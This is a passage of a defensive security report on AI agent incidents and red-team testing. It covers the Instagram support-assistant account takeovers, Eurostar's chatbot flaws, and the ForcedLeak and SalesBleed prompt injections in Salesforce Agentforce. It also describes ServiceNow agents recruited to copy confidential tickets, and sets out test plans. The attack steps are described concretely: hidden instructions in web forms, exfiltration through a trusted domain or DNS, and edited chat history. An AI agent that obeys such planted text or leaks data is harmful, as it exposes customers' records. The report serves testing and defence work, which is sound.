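Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that locked-out Instagram users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address they gave differed from the one on the account. It failed to check this properly and sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account, and whoever received a link could set a new password.

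Reporters described a slightly different sequence. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a video the hackers released shows the assistant adding a new email address to an account, then sending that address a one-time code that allowed a reset. eWeek's *Meta AI Support Exploit Hijacks Obama White House Instagram Account* adds that the news site TechCrunch verified that the inbox in the video received the code.

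The code proves only that the person in the chat can read the new inbox, which an attacker always can. It would have protected the owner only if the system had sent it to the old address.

The hacker in the video had also made their location appear to be near the victim's home. Location is easy to fake, so a familiar one is weak proof of identity, although an unexpected location is still a useful warning sign.

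### From the first takeovers to the notices

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Meta launches the assistant widely; Telegram users are already discussing the weakness |
| 17 April | The breach begins, according to the official record |
| 31 May | Instructions spread on several Telegram channels; Meta discovers the attacks |
| 1 June | The first press reports appear; Meta announces a fix |
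| 2 June | More users report losing their accounts |
| 5 June | Meta writes to Nebraska's attorney general |
| 19 June | Meta notifies affected users, according to the official record |

The April date comes from the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The evidence for March is weaker. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* attributes that date to 404 Media, which had seen the Telegram discussions. If both dates are right, some people knew about the weakness for weeks before the first takeover that Meta has confirmed.

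Meta doesn't explain how it discovered the attacks on 31 May. By then, hackers had defaced well-known accounts and were circulating a video of the method, so publicity may have alerted the company before its own monitoring did.

Meta writes that on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled every reset link the faulty system had produced. It then made the owners of affected accounts pass a security check before logging in. However, The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* relays TechCrunch's report that users were still losing accounts on 2 June, and that Telegram users claimed the method still worked.

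These accounts may be compatible. Some owners may not have noticed an earlier theft until Tuesday, and others may have been unable to log in because of Meta's new security check. The people on Telegram were also selling stolen usernames, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. But nobody outside Meta can rule out that the first fix was incomplete.

### Who lost accounts

The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, linked the hackers' claims to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed to reporters that someone had hacked the White House account but disputed that they had used this method.

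Most victims were less famous. Short usernames sell for high prices, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that the hackers claimed the ones they stole were worth more than half a million dollars. Anyone who got into an account could also have read its private messages and the owner's date of birth. Meta writes that it doesn't know what data, if any, the attackers viewed.

Maine's listing gives 20,225 people affected in total, 30 of them in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, treats the total as a minimum, but The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers it a maximum. Meta's letter supports treating it as a maximum, at least for the 37 users Meta counted in Nebraska. Meta counted people whose password the tool had reset, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account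 an outsider had probably entered. It calls this count an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners.

The listing doesn't show whether the total covers only the US. Maine and Nebraska together have about 1% of the country's population and 67 of the affected users. If the rate were the same in every state, there would be about 6,700 victims nationwide. The total is three times that, so it may well include people in other countries.

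### Did two-factor authentication help?

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof at login besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing an account's email address let the hackers complete this step. Meta maintains that they could log in only to accounts without two-factor authentication.

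Meta is probably right, because the hackers who released the video admitted that their method had failed against every account with a second factor, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Meta had a reason to play down the damage, but this admission came from people with a reason to exaggerate it. Tangermann may have confused the emailed code with the second factor.

Engadget reported that hackers could still request password resets for accounts with two-factor authentication, but couldn't take them over. The ownership check had therefore failed for these accounts too, and only a separate barrier at login protected them. Meta's count of 20,225 leaves them out, so it can't be taken as the number of accounts for which the check failed.

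### Was the model at fault?

Meta blames a bug in "a separate code path" and says the support tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended". This distinction helps a deployer work out what to fix, but it makes no difference to the owner of a stolen account, since Meta offered the whole system as one product.

Aiden Sinnott of the security company Sophos told the Guardian that the attack was a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thought it hardly qualified and blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to a function that could skip the entire recovery process. The Decoder likewise argues that the part of the system the AI could call lacked a fixed check, such as a confirmation sent to the original address.

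Willison's view fits the evidence better. Apart from a false claim to own the account, the published request contained no trick and no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. Ordinary software can also easily compare two email addresses. If the recovery service had done so, it would not have sent a link to a stranger, even if the model had accepted a false story. The medical clerk agent in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge had the same weakness, because its lookup tool accepted any patient's number.

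A more suspicious model might have refused some of the requests. Meta hasn't published the assistant's instructions, so outsiders can't tell whether it was also supposed to check ownership. The emergency response doesn't show whether the recovery service was unsafe regardless of the model, because Meta removed the assistant and the faulty code together. Meta could test this by sending the same account name and email address directly to the service, without a model. If the service sent a link, it was unsafe whatever the model did. Meta plans to repair the service's check.

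Human agents also need software that blocks links from being sent to the wrong address, because people can be corrupt or gullible. Some commentators blamed automation itself. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller, but the same article notes that thieves used to steal usernames by bribing telecoms staff to transfer a victim's phone number.

### The test that would have found it

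A tester could have exposed the fault with one test account and an inbox not linked to it. Without logging in, the tester would name the account and ask the system to change its email address to that inbox. The oracle would compare the account record before and after the request, as in Larkfield's test of email changes.

The oracle should also cover outgoing mail. Meta says the system sent the reset link to a new address, and the letter doesn't mention any change to the address on the account. A tester who checked only the account's email field could therefore have recorded a pass even though a working link had gone to the wrong inbox.

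A fault in ordinary software usually appears every time, so this test doesn't need a skilled attacker or hundreds of runs. The model's responses may vary, so it would be sensible to try a few wordings and also to call the recovery service directly.

Meta hasn't disclosed how it tested the tool. Cooperative testers could easily have missed the fault, because an employee pretending to be locked out would give the address on their own account and receive the link.

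The matching legitimate request is hard to design because not every owner still has the old inbox. Those who do should receive the link there. But some people lose their email account and their Instagram password together, and a strict comparison of addresses turns all of them away. Many of them would have no one else to ask for help, since users whose accounts had been stolen told 404 Media that they couldn't reach a human. The selfie video that Meta introduced in 2025 could give them another way to prove who they are. The tester would then need a second pair of cases, in which the real owner passes the video check and a stranger fails it.

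### A one-dollar car and a set of stolen keys

The right test depends on what the attacker wants. In 2023, a user got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to offer a car for one dollar. Unlike Meta's assistant, the chatbot could only write text, so no record changed and a check of the dealership's sales database would have found nothing wrong. The tester has to read the reply and decide whether it promises something the company doesn't want to provide.

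A one-dollar offer is absurd enough that the dealership could treat it as a joke. A chatbot that promised 10% off would be more dangerous because a customer could reasonably believe it. Tangermann notes that chatbots have also invented company policies, and some of these cases have ended in lawsuits. A deployer therefore can't dismiss a false promise just because no money changed hands during the chat.

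In 2025, attackers stole access tokens, the digital keys that connected Drift, a chat product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, to its customers' other systems. They used the tokens to get at the data in those systems. Because the attackers did not need to talk to a chatbot, the breach would have happened even if the chatbot had refused every hostile message.

| Incident | How the attacker got in | What the attacker gained | A test that could expose the weakness |
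|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | A false claim to own an account | Control of real accounts | Request a change without proof of ownership, then read the account record and outgoing mail |
| Chevrolet dealership | Persuasion in the chat | A written offer | Ask for a forbidden price, then read the reply |
| Salesloft Drift | Stolen access tokens | Data in customers' systems | Use a test token outside the chat product and record what it opens |

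A company could pass the first two tests and still fail the third. Suppose Larkfield gives an outside chat product a token that can read every order. Larkfield's order lookup may check that Ana sees only her own orders, but a thief with the token would bypass that check. Larkfield can limit the damage by giving the product access to fewer records, making tokens expire quickly and raising an alarm when someone uses one to download orders in bulk, but testers can't check these safeguards by talking to the agent.

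### What incidents can't establish

The Instagram takeovers show that a large company can deploy an AI support tool without a working ownership check, and that criminals will find the gap and profit from it. A simulated experiment can't show this as convincingly. But the case provides no attack success rate. Meta hasn't published how many people tried the method, how many resets went through in total, or how many honest users the tool helped.

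Losses can be hard to attribute to a particular incident. According to a letter to Meta published by NAAG (2024), the association of US state attorneys general, complaints to New York's attorney general about account takeovers on Meta's platforms rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023, well before the assistant existed. Someone who lost an Instagram account in May 2026 may therefore have been attacked with an older method. Meta's count is better evidence than a list of complaints because it starts from resets made through this tool.

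Early reports can also be badly wrong about scale. Fast Company Middle East's *Hackers found a way to make Meta’s AI hand over Instagram accounts* reported that hundreds of accounts were affected. The official total was 20,225, which became public because Meta filed a breach notice. A retailer whose agent pays improper refunds may not have to file such a notice if no personal data leaked, and it has good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

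The company itself also misses many failures. When an attacker obtains a reset link, the conversation can look quick and successful in the support log. Satisfaction scores don't reveal the problem, because the attacker got what they asked for. The account owner may complain, but when the failure is an improper refund, no customer has a reason to complain.

Counting incidents in a public database wouldn't solve this. The Chevrolet joke, which produced an embarrassing screenshot, and the Instagram takeovers, which affected up to 20,225 people, might each appear as one entry. A rise in entries could also mean that more companies use AI agents, or that journalists have become more interested in them.

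Providers' own counts have a different gap, because they include only what the providers detect. Meta reported in March that early tests of its new AI enforcement systems had found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. These were attempts to trick people into giving away their login details, not attacks on the support assistant. A rise in that figure could come from more scams or better detection.

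A deployer can get a better estimate from its own records. Larkfield could take a random sample of 300 email changes made by its agent and contact each customer at the old address or by phone. If all 300 confirmed the change, the rule of three would put the share of improper changes below about 1%. Larkfield couldn't count a customer who doesn't answer as having confirmed, because a person who has lost an account may also have lost access to the old inbox.

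## Flaws that security researchers found in live products

Thieves found the flaw in Meta's account recovery and used it for weeks. Security researchers look for similar flaws in live products, but they normally report them to the vendor and wait for a fix before publishing. Their write-ups explain attacks in far more detail than breach notices do, but are weaker evidence about losses, because a researcher who finds a way to reach customers' records usually stops there.

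### Eurostar's editable conversation

Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, has a chatbot on its website for general questions. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners examined it in 2025. Eurostar hadn't hired him, and he started from the public chat window. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes the weaknesses Donald reported.

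The most important flaw was in how Eurostar's server checked the conversation history. With each new message, the visitor's browser sent the server the whole conversation. A filter checked the newest message, and if it passed, it received a cryptographic signature, a code that proves the filter approved it. But the server verified only the latest signature. Donald could therefore rewrite an earlier message in his browser and send it along with a harmless new one, and the model received the rewritten text unchecked. He used this to extract the system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

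This design would be much riskier in a refund agent. If Larkfield's server relied on the browser's copy of the chat, Ana might be able to insert a message in which the agent had already approved her refund. Larkfield can prevent this by keeping the conversation on its own server and accepting only the new message from the browser.

The chat window also displayed replies unsafely. Eurostar had instructed the model to write links in HTML, the code that makes up web pages, and the window treated whatever the model wrote as part of the page. Donald got the model to write HTML he chose. A criminal could use this flaw to show a false link or run a script, but Donald demonstrated it only in his own browser. Security engineers call this self-XSS, cross-site scripting (running one's own code in a web page) that affects only the attacker.

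Finally, the server accepted simple made-up strings as conversation and message identifiers, when it should have required the long random codes it used itself. Donald never tried to open anyone else's chat, so the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion in Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* that the system didn't properly check whether a chat belonged to the user. He warned that an attacker might be able to plant a script that later ran in another user's chat window, but he didn't test the full attack.

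### Was it a vulnerability?

Eurostar told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protected all customer data. Donald agreed that his prompt injection exposed no other user's data. City AM's headline, *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, is therefore misleading. TechRadar's milder headline, *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, still overstates the risk, because Eurostar would first have had to connect the chatbot to customers' records for it to expose them.

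mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for red teaming language models, argues that most of Donald's findings weren't vulnerabilities at all. In this view, an attacker has to cross a security boundary and do some demonstrable harm. Someone who gets past the filter on a public help bot has only steered it with different text, and Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts of their own accord. mldangelo counts the HTML fault as a real bug of low severity. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, doesn't accept self-XSS unless it affects other accounts.

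This is a fair assessment of the harm that Donald demonstrated. It is less reassuring about the identifiers, because opening strangers' chats would have gone beyond what he was permitted to test. Eurostar's own testers could have checked whether this was possible by starting a chat that contained a canary and trying to open it from another browser.

The severity of a display fault depends on who else sees the chat. mldangelo notes that Eurostar's fault could become a real attack if support staff opened transcripts on a page that ran the hidden code. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a more damaging case involving Lena, Lenovo's customer service chatbot. Researchers found that attackers could combine prompt injection with a display fault to steal session cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a browser logged in. A thief with a valid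 cookie may be able to act as its owner without a password. Lenovo has since patched the fault.

### Six months to publication

According to City AM, Pen Test Partners emailed Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and again on 18 June, and received no answer. Nearly a month after the first report, Pen Test Partners used LinkedIn to contact Eurostar's head of security, who directed it to the reporting programme it had already used. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced that programme and had no record of the report.

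SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports the security firm's claim that a Eurostar security executive suggested the firm's persistence could look like blackmail. Donald replied that blackmail requires a threat and that nobody had made one. Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email. It also told City AM that it had promptly addressed any issues found during early testing, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the disclosure dates.

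Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December. Willing writes that the firm had confirmed the fixes by then, but also quotes Donald, who was unsure whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". Larkfield could avoid this confusion by recording each report as it arrives, naming the employee responsible for it, and inviting the finder to repeat the attack after the fix.

In July 2026, Rein Security made a much stronger claim about a major retailer's shopping assistant. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* relays the security company's account of how its researchers linked a series of weaknesses in the assistant. Rein says an attacker could have used the app's public interface to bypass security controls and run actions on the retailer's internal systems, which would be the step missing from the Eurostar case. Rein hasn't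 named the retailer, so outsiders can't ask the retailer to confirm the flaw, the data at risk or a fix. The claim is therefore weak evidence that such a chain worked, though it is a good reason to test a shopping assistant for one.

### One web form and two ways out

An attacker had to use Eurostar's chatbot to exploit it, but an outsider can attack some employee systems just by filling in a form. Many companies that use Salesforce have a public Web-to-Lead form, where potential customers leave their details and say what they want. Salesforce saves the answers as a record called a lead. When an employee later has an Agentforce agent process that lead, the agent reads the text the outsider entered.

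In 2025, researchers at Noma Security found a flaw in Salesforce Agentforce that they named ForcedLeak. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how they hid instructions in a form's description field, which has room for thousands of words. An agent that followed the instructions could collect customer data and send it to an outside web address.

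Salesforce guarded against data theft with a list of the web domains its pages could contact. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it. According to Noma, as quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, the domain kept its trusted status after it expired, so a buyer could have used it to receive stolen data.

Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, and affected any organisation using Agentforce with the form enabled. Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents.

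In June 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs reported another leak, which they called SalesBleed, through the same form. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* explains that the attacker needed no Salesforce login and the employee didn't have to click on anything. The hidden instructions told the agent to look up company names and deal sizes. The data then left through DNS, the system computers use to find the numerical address behind a website's name. A DNS lookup can pass the name to a server the attacker controls, so data hidden in the name can escape even if no page loads. This method evaded the control that removed untrusted links from the agent's output.

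| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Noma Security | Zenity Labs |
| Reported to Salesforce | 28 July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Access needed | The public web form | The public web form |
| Way out for the data | An expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | DNS lookups that evaded the removal of untrusted links |
| Data within reach | Customer records | Any record the agent's query tool could read, such as accounts and contacts |
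| Fix | Domain recovered and trusted addresses enforced | Link removal repaired by 18 August 2026 |

Neither case is evidence that criminals took anything. Despite its title, SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes what an attacker could have done. Infosecurity Magazine's account of SalesBleed covers Zenity's own attack and mentions no real victim.

In both cases, Salesforce blocked one route for sending data out but left attackers able to plant instructions. This is understandable, because companies need to receive text from strangers and nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore instructions hidden in it. But Salesforce then has to find every other route before an attacker does. After it fixed ForcedLeak, a tester who only repeated Noma's attack could have recorded a pass while data could still leak through DNS. A better test would keep the planted instructions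 and try other ways of getting data out.

According to Zenity's researchers, this kind of attack requires an agent that reads text from outsiders, displays links or images, and has tools that reach sensitive data. A deployer can prevent the attack by removing any one of these conditions. An agent that sorts leads, for example, may not need to display links. It may also need access only to the lead it is sorting, in which case hidden instructions could steal little except the text the attacker had typed in.

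Other vendors have had the same problem. In an article on attacks that recur across products, Zenity describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could plant text in an email and send data out in the address of an image, through a Microsoft domain that Copilot trusted. A company that read about EchoLeak could have tested its own web forms for the same weakness before anyone published ForcedLeak.

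### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use for help-desk tickets and other internal requests, and it has 8,400 business customers, according to SecurityBrief UK. ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find each other and pass on work they can't do alone. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, showed in 2025 that an attacker can exploit this cooperation.

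AppOmni describes the experiment. Costello used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that reads and categorises tickets and another that can create and change records. He made both available only to an administrator. The attacker had a separate account that could create tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

1. The attacker created a ticket with instructions hidden in its description.
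2. The administrator had the categorising agent process that ticket, as part of ordinary work.
3. The instructions called for text from a confidential ticket, and the software brought in the agent that could change records.
4. That agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email data out of the system. He ran these tests in his own set-up, so they show what an attacker could do but don't show that anyone has stolen data.

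A tester who checked tool calls one at a time could easily miss this leak. Every call would have passed Larkfield's authorisation rule, because the agents ran with the administrator's rights, and the administrator could both read the confidential ticket and edit the attacker's. Running an agent under its user's identity is normally a sensible precaution, but here it let the attacker use the victim's privileges.

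A non-interference test would catch the leak, because changing the confidential ticket would also change the contents of the attacker's ticket. Placing a canary in the confidential ticket would also reveal the copying, and that test needs only one database.

ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended. The company updated its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was more alarming because the danger came from expected behaviour under default settings.

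ServiceNow can reasonably argue that customers control whether the attack works. It works only if the agents' tools run without human approval, and customers can require approval for any tool that changes records or sends email. Customers can also put agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets can't pass tasks to one that changes them.

But customers have to know to do this. Agents published to the same channel join the same team and become visible to each other by default, and both available models supported the feature. Costello thinks companies should have to switch the feature on themselves. That seems right, since few administrators would knowingly let an agent that sorts tickets call on one that can grant administrator rights.

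Costello told AdExchanger that a human in the loop was the only real fix, but acknowledged that requiring approval would undercut the automation. His own write-up is less absolute, since separate teams limit the damage without anyone having to approve each step. The vendor will not patch behaviour it considers correct, so Larkfield would remain exposed if its engineer only installed security updates.

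### Account isolation and ordinary web flaws

Check Point, another security company, reported a flaw in the isolation between ChatGPT accounts in September 2026. Isolation has to hold everywhere the service keeps data, which may include stored conversations, uploaded files, shared links and any memory carried from one chat to the next. A tester can open two accounts, put a different canary in each of these places in one account, and search for them from the other. Asking the model about the first account isn't enough, because a leak may occur in a file download or web request that doesn't pass through the model.

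Attackers may be able to compromise an AI system without sending the model a hostile message. In 2026, an automated agent compromised an internal AI platform at the consulting company McKinsey through ordinary web flaws. Common examples of such flaws are a page that fails to require a login and a form whose contents the database runs as commands. These flaws can be especially damaging in an AI system because one database may hold users' questions, uploaded documents and the system prompts. Someone who can change a system prompt there can alter the answers that every user receives.

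Obscurity protects an internal tool less when attacks are automated. A person might not bother to try every address and input field of a tool that few people have heard of, but a program can do so easily. Larkfield should therefore include its staff tools in the test, even though customers never see them.

### What the test has to include

A tester who only sent hostile messages to the model and read the replies would have missed some of these failures. The filter on Eurostar's chatbot could have blocked every hostile message typed into the chat window and still not stopped the attack, which required editing the data sent between the browser and the server. Testing ServiceNow's categorising agent alone would not have shown that it could recruit another agent.

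The table adapts the cases to Larkfield. Each test uses accounts and records that Larkfield has created for the purpose.

| Boundary | Test | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | Edit an earlier message so that the agent seems to have approved Ana's refund | A refund that breaks the policy |
| Conversation identifiers | Request Ben's chat from Ana's browser | A canary from Ben's chat |
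| Display of replies | Put a harmless script in a chat, then open it in the customer's window and the staff's transcript viewer | The script runs in either place |
| Outgoing data | Hide instructions in a delivery note, then have an employee's agent summarise the order | A canary in a web request, a DNS lookup or an email |
| Cooperation between agents | Give an agent that only reads notes a hidden request for a refund | A refund, or a call to another agent that can pay one |
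| Services behind the model | Call the order lookup directly as Ana and ask for Ben's order | Any part of Ben's record |

Testing the model is still useful, because ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and the ServiceNow attack all needed a model that followed planted instructions, and a more robust one would have stopped some attempts. But an attacker can submit a web form many times, so a low success rate per attempt isn't enough to protect the data. A fix that blocks every way for the data to leave the system works however many times the attacker tries.

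Most of these tests, like the one for Meta's missing check, need few runs, but those that depend on a model following hidden instructions need many more. To save time, the tester can skip the model and make the harmful tool call directly, or write the forbidden link into a reply by hand. If the surrounding software blocks the call or link, Larkfield has a result that doesn't depend on how the model happened to respond.

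### Who publishes, and what stays unpublished

Many of those who found these flaws sell protection against such flaws. SecurityWeek notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform. AppOmni's write-up repeatedly promotes AgentGuard, its product for monitoring agents, and SecurityBrief UK's article on AppOmni's new protection for ServiceNow cites the same research as evidence that the protection is needed.

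A commercial motive is more likely to affect how a finder describes the danger than whether the finding is true. The finder may, for example, dwell on data that an attacker might have reached. Salesforce repaired both of the leaks in Agentforce, and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that Costello described, so these cases don't rest only on the finder's word. Most of AppOmni's advice also concerns settings that a ServiceNow customer can change without buying AgentGuard. Rein's claim deserves more caution because nobody can check it against a statement from the retailer.

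Researchers rarely publish their failures, so readers can't use published flaws to calculate an attack success rate or the share of products that are unsafe. If one team breaks five of the 50 products it attacks, another breaks all five it attacks, and both publish only their successes, readers see five broken products from each team and can't tell that the first team failed 90% of the time. Serpa and colleagues' study of system prompts is more informative because they reported how many models they attacked and which ones withstood the attacks.

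Published cases also concentrate on well-known products, where a flaw affects many customers and attracts the most attention. Two leaks in Agentforce don't show that it is less secure than a smaller rival that nobody has examined, and it may be more secure now that Salesforce has closed them. Some flaws probably stay secret because a company ignores the report, or because the finder lacks legal protection or fears an accusation like the one Eurostar made.

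Larkfield can avoid much of this bias by trying each published attack on a test copy of its own system. For example, it can check whether a delivery note can make the system send Ben's address to an outside server. The result doesn't depend on what the researcher who found the flaw was selling, or on how many other products that researcher had failed to break.

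## How organisations run these tests, and what standards and law require

Most firms that publicly describe how they test AI agents sell either the testing or the agents, so their accounts are better evidence of how to organise a test than of how often agents fail.

### Permission, scope and inventory

Larkfield's testers need written permission before they send the first message, because the same actions without permission may be a crime. The permission should list the systems and accounts the testers may attack, the test dates, and an employee who can stop the test at any hour. Larkfield can give permission only for systems it controls. Its agent relies on a rented model and a payment company, so the testers also have to check what both providers' terms allow.

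Firms disagree about how much a test should cover. *Red teaming conversational AI agents* (Deutsch, 2026) describes how Parloa, which sells customer-service agents, tests them for its business customers. A test takes a few weeks and covers the agent's prompt, tool use, content controls and handovers to staff, but not attacks on networks and servers. SRLabs, a security consultancy, instead looks first for exposed settings and excessive privileges and tests the model last, according to its *AI Security*. In one case it published, a company had left a debugging mode on in a public AI assistant. This opened a path to administrator credentials and then to the identity tokens that the assistant held, without involving the model.

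SRLabs stresses that this is a single case, but it shows that an agent could pass a test with Parloa's scope while the system around it was easy to attack. Parloa's narrower scope is reasonable if somebody else tests the rest of the system. Larkfield needs both kinds of test, and each report should say which parts it covers.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft recommend deciding where to start by listing the possible harms and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them (*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, 2025). For Larkfield, one harm is a refund to the wrong person, so the testers would trace every route that ends in a payment.

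The next step is to list the agent's tools and credentials. In an example from SRLabs, an assistant needs to read the ticket its user has opened and search the public help pages, but its account can also read every other ticket, read the internal wiki and call the tool that manages user accounts. An attacker who takes control of the assistant can use all of this extra access. Larkfield should remove it before the test attacks begin, because removing it usually takes less work than measuring how often an attacker can get the model to misuse it.

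### A test copy with working integrations

The testers need a staging copy, a separate version of the system with invented customers. It should use the same model version, system prompt, tools and permission checks as the live system. Payments can go to the payment company's test service, and emails can go to an inbox the testers control.

The parts of a system that testers replace affect which flaws they can find. If Meta's testers had swapped the account recovery service for a dummy that always reported success, they could not have found the missing ownership check, because the check was missing from that service. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated attack tools, keeps each application's own code and replaces only the outside services. For example, an email application connects to an imitation of Gmail, and a shop's database returns to a saved snapshot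 between runs.

Simulating the tools as well is cheaper. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested customer-service agents with synthetic customers and simulated tool outputs before release. Across four versions that went live, the simulated scores correlated highly with scores from production. That is a small sample, and the study covered ordinary service rather than attacks. Such a simulation may help Larkfield choose between two prompts, but it can't reveal a missing check in a refund service it never calls.

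### From an odd reply to a regression test

SRLabs gives its testers more access in three stages. They begin as ordinary users, then receive the prompt structure and tool connections, and finally see the architecture and code. This order lets one team show both what an outsider can achieve and what an insider would find.

Testers usually look for promising attacks by hand, then use programs to vary them. Parloa runs the programs first, then has an expert examine the weak areas. Its simulated attackers follow 30 to 40 scenarios, which produce 1,000 to 1,500 or more conversations. For workflows such as payments, Parloa also arranges scenarios in a grid. Larkfield's grid might combine three verification results (right code, wrong code, no code) with two delivery dates and two refund amounts, making 12 cells. If only the cells with a wrong code fail, the engineers know to examine how the system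 handles wrong codes.

Deutsch claims that this number of conversations is enough to detect even rare failures, which is true when many scenarios can expose the same weakness. But each scenario gets only about 25 to 50 conversations, and an attack that works once in a hundred tries has only a 22% to 39% chance of succeeding at least once in that many.

The testers confirm a suspected failure by repeating it from a clean starting state and checking the records. SRLabs reports a weakness only after showing that an attacker could reach it and what they would gain. It also tells the client what it ruled out. Zhou and colleagues write that a timeout, or an attack that never reached the agent, is not evidence that the agent resisted, so Larkfield's report should count such runs separately.

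The people who built the product normally make the repairs. Deutsch writes that stronger wording in the system prompt can close many injection failures, but there is good evidence against relying on it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested two defences that change only the text the model receives. One marks trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but a program that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Deutsch also recommends stricter conditions on tool calls, which are a much better way to protect refunds and customer records.

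After the repair, Parloa runs the same attacks again and checks whether anything else has broken. Repeating the attacks is necessary but not enough, because a new prompt may block only the old wording. In *CART* (2026), adaptive testing found more failures than replaying fixed attacks for every model on which the researchers could compare the two. A retest should therefore include new variations of the attacks, as well as legitimate requests to check that the repaired agent doesn't refuse them.

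The last step is to turn confirmed attacks into regression tests that run automatically before each release. Both *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommend this. A check on the order lookup needs only one run. But if an attack succeeded in 3% of runs, a single run would pass 97% of the time without any fix. It would take about 100 runs to have a 95% chance of catching the attack.

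### Testing the live system

Some faults exist only in production. A debugging mode, for example, is a fault in a live system but normal on a staging copy, so a tester who found one on the copy would have no reason to report it. Live systems also contain old permissions, badly labelled documents and fraud controls that a copy may lack.

Larkfield should test the live system after the staging tests, and mostly to check that the two match. The testers should use accounts that Larkfield owns, pay refunds only to a company card, and keep planted instructions out of any record that a real customer or employee might open. They also need rules for when to stop:

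- A real customer's data appears.
- Money or data goes to an account or server outside the test.
- The service slows down or returns errors to customers.
- The testers can't undo a change.
- Somebody else seems to be attacking at the same time.

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) shows why the third rule is needed. In a test of a fictional travel agent, a request for everything about every hotel in Cornwall made the agent call an outside service until it reached that service's usage limit. In production, honest customers would have lost service too.

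### What should trigger another test

| Change | What may go wrong | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | It follows attacks the old one refused, or refuses valid requests | All attacks that depend on the model, and the matching legitimate requests |
| Edited system prompt | The agent uses its tools more freely | The same set |
| New or changed tool | The agent gains an action, or two tools become dangerous together | The inventory, direct calls to the tool, and attacks that combine tools |
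| Wider permissions | A lookup that was safe reaches new records | Access tests for every tool that uses those permissions |
| New source of text, such as a web form | Outsiders can plant instructions | Planted-text attacks and checks on outgoing data |
| Newly published attack | It exposes an old weakness | That attack, with variations |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists model updates, new tools and prompt changes as reasons to test again. Permission changes are another reason, since Tymshare's compiler became unsafe after a change to its permissions alone. The vendor of a rented model may also update it without any action by Larkfield. Larkfield can ask for a version that stays the same, where the vendor offers one, and run a small set of attacks every day to detect changes.

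Continuous testing is worthwhile mainly because small changes can have large effects. In Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment, a system prompt that encouraged tool use made GPT-5.2 far more likely to make forbidden calls. That is a strong reason to rerun old tests, but rerunning them may not reveal new kinds of weakness. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) warns that repeating an exercise may not widen its coverage if the organisation assembles the team in the same way. Larkfield could run its regression tests after every change and bring in different testers once a year, or sooner if the agent gains a tool that moves money.

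### What the testing teams found

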